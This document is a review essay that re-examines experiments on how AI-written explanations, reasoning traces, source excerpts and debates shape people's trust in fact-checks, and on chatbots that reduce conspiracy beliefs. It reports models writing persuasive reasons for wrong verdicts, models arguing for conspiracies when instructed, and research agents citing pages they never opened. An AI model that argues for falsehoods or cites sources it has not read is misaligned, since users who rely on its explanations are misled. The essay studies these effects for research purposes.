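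Speed may matter as much as wording. *Needs More Ratings* reviews studies which found that notes typically appeared only after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. AI can speed up the writing, and Miller and colleagues report that their system was the first to propose a note on 60% of posts. But volunteers still have to rate a note before anyone else sees it, whereas a platform can add a warning without an explanation immediately.

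Li and Bakker measured how helpful volunteers found the notes. They did not measure whether readers changed their minds about the posts or compare the notes with warnings that gave no explanation. X could test what the explanations add by showing a random group of users a one-line warning in place of each note, then comparing how often this group and other users repost marked and unmarked posts.

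## Written reasons shown beside the source documents

The notes on X cite sources, but readers usually have to leave the post to check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues let participants open excerpts from the source documents with one click, on the same screen as an AI's verdict, and varied the written explanation that came with them.

The 208 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person saw eight real claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. A mid-sized language model had given each claim a verdict and a certainty score, based on two documents that participants could open. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They then ticked the kinds of information they had used.

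### The windmill claim in three versions

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly marked this as false, with 31% certainty. Each of three groups saw a different text below the verdict:

- The 69 people in the no-explanation group saw a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score.
- Another 69 saw reasons for the verdict. The claim came from a shortened quotation, and in the full version a badly placed windmill might never pay back its energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The other document confirmed that turbines generate more electricity than their production uses.
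- The remaining 70 saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, in the form of three phrases from the documents. The headline "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy invested" contradicted the claim and raised the AI's certainty. The words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" matched the claim and lowered it, and so did "expended to", which matched "invested in building".

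The uncertainty explanations came from CLUE, a method that Sun and colleagues designed to find agreements and conflicts between a claim and its evidence. CLUE did this badly in this example. The words it presented as agreeing with the claim come from the middle of a headline that denies them, and it left out the three-year payback, the best reason to reject the claim. One participant found some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused".

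The certainty score is also easy to misread. Someone who sees "false, with 31% certainty" might conclude that the claim is probably true. But if the model chooses the likelier of two verdicts, 31% can't be the probability it gives that verdict, which must be at least 50%. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, as CLUE does, and lay users are unlikely to guess this. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about such percentages. Some thought a percentage was the chance that an answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

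### Similar decisions with and without reasons

In the fact-checking experiment, people followed the AI 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The groups hardly differed:

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
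| Difference | 37 points | 37 points | 39 points |

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on reliance, people's confidence in their decisions or self-reported trust. Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 70 people per group, each shown four wrong verdicts, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly eight or nine points. The experiment could therefore have missed some increase in overreliance from reasons for the verdict, or some reduction from reasons for uncertainty.

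People followed the AI 63% of the time when the certainty score was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. Responding to the score could not improve their decisions, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the AI's verdicts were wrong at each level of certainty.

On a five-point scale, people also rated both reasons for the verdict (3.88) and reasons for uncertainty (3.80) as more helpful than the sentence without reasons (3.32). When they rated usefulness claim by claim, only the reasons for the verdict scored significantly higher than no explanation.

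The two kinds of reasons differed most when the AI was wrong. The AI marked "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" as true, with 73% certainty. All three points in the uncertainty explanation counted against that verdict, and one quoted the words "not all tea bags", so a reader could suspect a mistake without opening a source document. The reasons for the verdict quoted the same document, but started one sentence later, at "the vast majority of brands", and described exposure to microplastics as "nearly universal". Someone who read only these reasons would have missed the words that refute the claim unless they opened the document. Warren and colleagues do not report results for individual claims, so it is unclear how many people found those words that way.

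### Reasons as a substitute for reading

Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than the explanation (52%), the verdict (41%), the certainty score (31%) or their own knowledge (20%). All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document.

People opened fewer documents when they had written reasons. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% when they had reasons for the verdict and 55% when they had reasons for uncertainty. The reasons quoted the documents, so many people probably felt they had read enough, perhaps after opening only one of the two.

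That saves time, and in this experiment it did not make decisions measurably worse. But it makes readers depend more on the quotations being accurate and fairly chosen. The researchers checked and edited the explanations by hand, yet the published materials still contain errors. One explanation misquotes a claim about 82% of gun owners as 18%, and another attributes a passage to the wrong document. Nobody edits a chatbot's explanations before users read them, and users who skip the documents won't notice when an error matters.

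People who saw written reasons opened fewer documents but reported using the evidence about as often as people who didn't (71% and 65%, compared with 68%). One document may have been enough for them, or they may have counted the quotations in the explanation as evidence. Neither measure is ideal, since people can open a document without reading it or tick "evidence" without thinking much about it.

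Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people judge the AI's output successfully, whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. A group with the same explanations but no documents would have tested this claim.

The pilot sessions offer some indirect support. When the researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. To direct attention back to the AI, the researchers instead asked whether to use its verdict, and added the time limit. Even after these changes, participants named the documents more often than anything else.

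### Why one click may matter

People rarely look at sources when they have to follow a link. Warren and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In an earlier study with health questions, the rate was about 7%. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found low rates on every chatbot it tested. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. People were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

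For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Almost 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. One person they interviewed said she probably wouldn't check a link if she was in a rush. The interviewees preferred sources that expanded inside the chat and showed excerpts, because these took less effort to check.

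When an excerpt is on the same screen, readers don't have to load another site and search it for the relevant passage. This could explain much of the gap between the click rates for links and the near-universal opening of documents in the fact-checking experiment, but the studies differ in other ways. The fact-checking participants had to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and they had only two short texts to read, which the explanations cited by number. A direct test would randomly assign readers to get either the excerpts or links to the same pages.

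Links can affect people who never click on them. As Kim and colleagues point out, sources might reduce overreliance if people check them, but increase reliance if people treat the links themselves as a sign of credibility. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) provides some evidence for the second effect. The researchers built a website that answered people's questions with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised self-reported trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, perhaps because they already had doubts or found the sources irrelevant.

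A link also doesn't show that the AI read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that five AI research systems mostly cited pages they had seen only in search results. None of the five opened more than 30% of the pages it cited, and one, Opus 5.5, opened at most 2.3%. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, participants could open the same two texts that the model had used. A product that shows excerpts would need to let readers open the texts the AI used for them to find out whether it misread its evidence.

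### What the task left out

Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that opinions about particular outlets would not affect the results, and told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Outside an experiment, much of the effort goes into deciding whether to believe a source. One pilot participant wanted the names in order to know "how trustworthy the evidence is".

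Many participants complained about the missing source names, and some tried to guess how good a source was from its format, its language or, most often, its use of statistics. A document could therefore gain credibility just by containing numbers. Names can also reveal a source's interests. Both documents for the tea bag claim, for example, came from companies that sell plastic-free tea and have an interest in warning people about plastic, but readers could work this out only because the brand names remained in the text.

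The experiment also tested only AI mistakes that readers could correct from the documents, since at least one document contained the necessary information for each of the four wrong verdicts. For example, the AI rejected a claim that few parts of Northern Ireland have less woodland than Lagan Valley, although one document stated that this was "fair to say". Reading the evidence helps with such mistakes, but it helps much less when the search has returned an unreliable page or missed the important one, because the documents then support the wrong verdict.

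The choice between using the AI and doing more research also makes the results harder to interpret. People who chose more research after a wrong verdict may have spotted the mistake or just been cautious. The researchers asked for the reason, with "The AI is incorrect" as one option, but do not report how often people chose it. Choosing more research also took no extra effort, since nobody had to do it. A participant who always chose it would have avoided overreliance completely without judging a single claim. The 73% and 36% therefore show that people were more willing to accept correct verdicts than wrong ones, but they do not measure how many claims people would have judged correctly.

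### Trust and checking

After the eight claims, participants rated their trust in the AI on ten statements, for a total between 10 and 50. People with higher scores followed the AI more often (r = 0.43) and used its explanations more (r = 0.26), but used the documents less (r = −0.29).

The paper also reports the correlation between trust and following the AI within each group, and all three values are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These values and the positive overall correlation cannot both be right. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups that trusted the AI more also followed it much more. Here the groups' average trust was almost the same (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0), so the overall correlation should be close to the average of the three values, −0.29. The paper reports that same figure for trust and use of the documents, so the group values may belong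 to that comparison. The positive overall correlation is probably correct, because it agrees with the regression reported alongside it.

Even so, it reveals little about cause and effect. Several of the ten statements are about whether people would act on the AI's information, which is close to measuring whether they follow it. Sun calls the same scale "subjective reliance" in a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment. The link between low trust and reading documents could run in either direction. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while others trusted the AI less after seeing that its verdict contradicted the evidence.

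### Two explanations that disagree

Readers who have the source documents can check an explanation against them. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who saw explanations but no verdict or evidence. GPT-4o wrote two kinds of explanation for claims from PolitiFact, and the explanations sometimes contradicted each other. Content explanations covered the claim's wording, such as emotional language. Social explanations covered who had made the claim and where, including the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy.

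In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. The second had 231 participants, covered politics as well, and showed the two explanations one after the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a range where the result depended on which explanation came first:

| Explanations | First experiment, COVID-19 | Second experiment, COVID-19 | Second experiment, politics |
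|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 48% | 56% |
| Content only | 73% | | |
| Social only | 71% | | |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 69–74% | 70–78% |
| Both, in disagreement | 61% | 32–35% | 22–29% |

In the first experiment, people who saw two agreeing explanations did significantly better than everyone else, while those who saw disagreeing explanations did no better than those who saw none. In the second, people were again far more accurate when the explanations agreed, and they did worse than chance when the explanations disagreed. The statistical tests in the second experiment did not include the group without explanations.

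Gong and colleagues recommend that designers make the two explanations agree, but their results only weakly support this. Each claim had only one pair of explanations, so the agreeing and disagreeing pairs were about different claims, and the claims with agreeing pairs may have been easier. In the first experiment, people in all the explanation groups mostly kept the answers they had given before reading anything, which also suggests that explanations account for only part of the differences. Scores below 50% could mean that the more convincing explanation was wrong for most of the claims with disagreeing pairs.

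Agreement was not a sign of accuracy either. In the larger set of claims from which the researchers chose those for the experiments, GPT-4o's own verdict was right for only 44% of claims with agreeing explanations, compared with 87% with disagreeing ones. The paper does not report how often the agreeing pairs in the experiments were right. If a designer forced explanations to agree, users might lose a warning that the case was uncertain.

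People in the first experiment rated pairs of conflicting explanations as more useful than either explanation alone, even though they judged the claims less accurately when shown the pairs. In the second experiment, some people wrote that the conflict made them think harder, while others wrote that it confirmed what they already believed or left them stuck. One person still found a claim hard to trust because of "the lack of concrete evidence".

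Neither kind of explanation could supply that evidence. For example, one true claim was that no city in New York State could quarantine itself without state approval. The sweeping word "No" suggested oversimplification, according to the content explanation, while the social explanation was that the speaker, Governor Andrew Cuomo, could be expected to know the state's rules. To decide which explanation to believe, a reader would have needed to see those rules.

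## Persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts

Readers given written reasons for a wrong verdict may believe the reasons as well as the verdict. In Yao's experiment, SHAP highlights made little difference to how likely people were to follow a wrong verdict. But in a study by Chen and colleagues, both tutors and lay people followed wrong advice more often when it came with written reasons. Schmitt and colleagues included two mislabelled articles but combined the results for all their displays, so it is unknown how written reasons affected readers' judgments of those articles.

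### Wrong verdicts on headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong verdicts with and without an explanation. In the study, 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise the rating. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason. Everyone got a mixture of correct and wrong verdicts. Another 610 people did the same with trivia statements.

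GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, wrote the reasons. Danry and colleagues gave it each headline followed by "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…", and it completed the sentence whether or not the verdict was correct. They call the explanations of wrong verdicts deceptive, although the model only did what the prompt required. They also filtered out repetitive or irrelevant texts, so the explanations were better than GPT-3's usual output.

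The table shows the average ratings after the AI's verdict, calculated from the published regression. The first row is an estimate of the ratings before it:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict (estimate) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

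Even without an explanation, a wrong verdict nearly eliminated discernment, leaving ratings of true headlines only 0.22 points above those of false ones. Adding an explanation lowered ratings of true headlines by another 0.25 points and raised ratings of false ones by the same amount, so people believed the false headlines more than the true ones. Explaining correct verdicts had a smaller effect, raising discernment from 1.94 to 2.16.

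Danry and colleagues give larger figures for what the explanations added to wrong verdicts, 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. These are interaction terms, which also include the explanations' effect on correct verdicts. Adding all the terms gives 0.25 points for both kinds of headline.

They also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. On false headlines, people changed their ratings by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. On true headlines, the changes were 0.94 and 0.54. (The published table labels these columns as headlines and trivia, but the numbers match those in the text for false and true headlines.)

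However, people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side, so deceptive explanations had more room to change them. Someone who first rates a false headline 2.0 can move only 1.0 point down, toward the correct answer, but 3.0 points up. On false headlines, honest explanations moved people 39% of the available distance and deceptive ones 23%. On true headlines, deceptive explanations moved them further, 41% against 32%. The evidence that an explanation makes a wrong verdict more convincing is therefore stronger than the evidence that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones.

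On trivia, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict had no significant effect. False statements averaged 2.29 with a correct verdict, 3.48 with a wrong one, and 3.47 with a wrong one and an explanation. Most people probably have no opinion about a trivia statement and accept the answer they are given, whereas a headline may conflict with something they already believe, so an explanation can make more difference. Danry and colleagues did not test this.

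Models much newer than GPT-3 can also argue for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that several frontier models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory when instructed to.

### Flawed logic, knowledge and trust

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For instance, "5G spreads COVID-19 because many cities have 5G masts" is invalid. Many cities do have 5G masts, but that doesn't show that 5G spreads the virus. "5G spreads COVID-19 because the virus travels on its radio waves" is valid, but its premise is false.

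False headlines averaged 2.58 when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. The average with a wrong verdict alone was 2.39, so an invalid explanation seems to have added little or nothing, though the numbers come from separate regressions. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46).

Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise faulty logic. That training might help with the second 5G argument but not with the first, which a reader can reject only by knowing or looking up how viruses spread. The valid and invalid explanations also accompanied different headlines, so other differences between the headlines may have caused part of the gap.

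Participants rated how much they knew about each headline's topic. Deceptive explanations of false headlines removed most of the advantage associated with higher self-rated knowledge, but they did not make people who rated themselves higher easier to mislead than others. People one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less when given a wrong verdict alone, and 0.05 points less when given a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, which is a stronger conclusion than their coefficients support.

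People who trusted the AI more were more likely to believe a false headline that it called true. This difference was almost the same without an explanation (0.32 points per standard deviation of trust) as with one (0.35), so the explanations persuaded sceptical people about as much as trusting ones. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, did not significantly change the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations.

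### Reasoning traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

Along with its answer, a chatbot may show its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace (as most big companies' products do) or an explanation written afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared all three in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem, much like a lay user reading a fact-check on an unfamiliar subject. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, three each saw one of the texts described above,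 and the last saw arguments for and against each answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
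| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

(The last column is the share of responses in which people found that the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.)

People rated the explanations written afterwards as most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them. They rated the traces, the only texts R1 had produced on the way to the answer, as least helpful. People also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the highest-rated explanations.

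Palod and colleagues write that traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust over the answer alone, but in their figures false trust was highest with the answer alone. People who saw only the answer accepted fewer correct answers, so wrong ones made up a larger share of those they accepted. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is easier to interpret. It was 3.8 percentage points higher with explanations written afterwards than with the answer alone, and no higher with traces. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 14 points. No difference in this rate between groups is larger than that, and the main text reports no significance tests.

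The differences within the trace group are much larger. People accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they did not (calculated from the published rates). They were also less accurate overall with traces they found helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). Palod and colleagues conclude that the more convincing these texts are, the worse people become at detecting wrong answers.

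But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call its trace helpful. The accuracy pattern also reversed for explanations written after the answer, with people judging more accurately when they found the text helpful (59.6% against 50.0%). So a high helpfulness rating is not evidence that an explanation exposes errors, but the study does not show that convincing explanations always hide them.

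### What earlier models did

Experiments from 2023 had already found that explanations could help or harm depending on whether the AI was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. One group of participants got no help. The other groups got ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or one argument for the claim and one against it. GPT-3.5's explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

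| Display | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

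People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said that a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave facts that confirmed it. One participant noticed that the explanation sounded "like it's actually agreeing with the claim". Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their wrong explanations harder to catch.

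Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents. They also found that explanations allowed quick checks but made people less likely to detect errors.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* tested ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 political headlines on 2,159 Americans. ChatGPT, also based on GPT-3.5, correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only three as true and four as false, and was unsure about 13, often because it had no information on the event.

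ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve discernment. People who saw them were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and 9.12 points more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about, than people who saw no fact-check. Readers may have taken "it is possible" as mild support. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT gave a clear and correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines, so this difference does not show that people prefer human explanations.

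Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but people still believe them when they are wrong. The chatbots that He and colleagues built on GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 80–91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. When they wrongly called a false headline true, trust in it rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. When they called a false headline unverifiable, trust in it fell by 0.49 and 0.66 points in the two experiments. Admitting uncertainty no longer made false headlines more believable, but in the first experiment it also reduced trust in true ones by 0.63 points.

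### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues hoped that showing people arguments for and against a claim would stop them from accepting a bad argument just because it was the only one they saw. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with a single explanation to 56% with two opposing ones. But on claims it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant.

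The drop occurred because a language model can make a plausible case for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. GPT-3.5's supporting argument repeated that he ranks third, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. Readers saw two confident statements and had no source to check them against.

Sometimes the weaker case was easy to spot. For the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, the opposing argument counted proposals for future missions as visits. In about 27% of their written reasons, participants noted that both texts supported the same answer, even though GPT-3.5 had instructions to argue for opposite ones. In about 42%, they went by which side seemed stronger, which is useful only if the stronger case is usually the true one.

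Palod and colleagues found similar results for arguments on both sides. People who saw these arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation (46.9% against 58.0%), but also fewer correct ones (67.7% against 74.0%). Compared with people who saw the answer alone, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. Palod and colleagues call two-sided arguments the only display that really helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But traces led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, and with 25 people per group neither result is precise.

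A longer exchange might let one side expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a significant improvement. When a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though participants could question the AI.

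The four percentages are weaker evidence for two-sided arguments than they seem. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The final scores are the fairer comparison, and the gap between them, about nine points, is within the margin of error for groups of roughly 80 to 90 people. Carro and colleagues also do not report separately how people did when the single AI argued for the truth, so it is unknown how much hearing a false case against a true statement lowers accuracy.

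Showing people alternative answers without a real debate between those answers may not be enough to help them catch a model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions it was unsure about. This helped them when the model was right but did not help significantly when it was wrong.

### Wrong reasons for correct verdicts

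An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Readers then reach the correct answer but may learn a false rule and apply it to the next case. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people who learned to distinguish three architectural styles in photographs.

Participants classified six buildings by architectural style on their own, then 12 with or without AI support, and finally six more on their own. The AI, GPT-4o, always named the right style, but for one group its explanation described features of a different style. For example, it might correctly label a building Art Nouveau and then point to features typical of Art Deco. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their answers.

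| Support during the middle stage | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Score for own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct style only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct style, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct style, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations gave significantly worse descriptions than people who had seen only the name of the style (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than the group without AI, but not significantly. In the final test, they classified fewer buildings correctly than people who had read correct explanations. Spitzer and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, although the p-value of 0.085 is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

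The people who saw wrong explanations still did better alone than the group without AI, probably because they learned something from the 12 correctly labelled photographs regardless of the text. A person reading about a single claim has no such series of examples. If the AI rightly rejects a health claim but gives a false biological reason, the reader has little except that reason to apply to the next claim.

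Even accurate AI help may not teach people to judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measured how well people judged claims during a conversation with an AI and later without it, and found no lasting improvement.

### The price of more caution

In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing a single explanation with opposing arguments or with source passages made people more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Which display is better overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI fact-checker is right about 90 of 100 claims, and people respond to each display as they did in that experiment. They would make these mistakes:

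| Display | On the 90 claims the AI gets right | On the 10 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 11.7 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| Passages | 18.9 | 4.6 | 23.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 24.3 | 4.4 | 28.7 |

Opposing arguments would prevent about two mistakes on the AI's wrong verdicts and cause nearly 13 on its correct ones. They would reduce the total number of mistakes only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. The same calculation with Palod and colleagues' results gives about 64%. Two-sided explanations look better in these experiments than they might in everyday use, because the AI was wrong on 22% of the items in one experiment and 50% in the other.

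The total counts every mistake equally, although some do more harm than others. For example, a designer could reasonably accept some extra doubt about correct verdicts on claims about drug doses, but not on claims about sports results.

Passages reduce accuracy less than opposing arguments do, but people need an extra minute and a half per claim, and the passages help only if the search finds the right ones. In Si and colleagues' test set, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Adding an explanation to the passages did not combine the advantages of both. With both, accuracy on GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts was 43%, lower than with passages alone, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim.

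Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when the AI is probably right and only the passages when it is probably wrong. Readers would then spend the extra time where it is most likely to help. This works only if the system's certainty is lower on the claims it gets wrong. Even then, the wrong verdicts with the highest certainty would come with a persuasive explanation.

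## Chatbot conversations that counter conspiracy beliefs with evidence

In most of the experiments so far, everyone who judged a claim read the same explanation of it. A chatbot can instead ask why a person believes something and then respond to those reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people.

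Psychologists have often attributed conspiracy beliefs to a need for certainty or control, or to group loyalty, and therefore expected evidence to make little difference. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and they can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may never mention the evidence that convinced a particular believer.

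### The original experiments

Each session had four steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The model received the theory, the person's reasons and their rating, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
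4. The participant rated the same sentence again.

Someone who believed the 5G theory because of the map of masts and outbreaks would get an answer about that map, perhaps that cities have both more masts and more people to infect. A control group chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. The analysis included only people who had initially rated their theory at 50 or higher.

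Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 2.4% of the control group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 27.4% of those who discussed their theory. Most of them still leaned towards believing it, but with less confidence. The effect was smaller (5.8 points) and uncertain (0.3 to 11.4) among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

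Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. Belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who did not respond had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still be 12.7 points. People who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to remember their lower rating for two months.

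A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The AI did not significantly reduce their belief, but this group was so small that the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

These figures come from the version of the paper that *Science* accepted in 2024. In 2026 the journal published an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the total sample from 2,190 to 2,094 and still showed a drop in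 belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

The original conversations combined evidence, a polite tone, long answers and a seemingly neutral machine, and any of these could have changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, therefore changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 and assigned 1,290 people to eight versions:

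| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, similar to the original | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the theory before giving detailed evidence | 10.3 |
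| AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the baseline. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It built as much rapport as in the baseline.

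The abstract of an earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, described the result of conversations without evidence as a null effect. The later analysis found the 3.8-point drop statistically significant. However, this experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. In the second experiment, such a group's ratings fell by 1.4 points, so part of the 3.8-point drop may not be due to what the AI wrote.

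The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and arguments and added more stories, so it is unclear which of these changes weakened the effect. The experiment also does not show that the other features are irrelevant. It could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it could have missed a loss of a third of the baseline effect.

Two of the versions tested how belief was measured. Participants rated a sentence that often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone might lower the rating after conceding one detail while still believing the theory. But belief fell just as much when the sentence left that evidence out.

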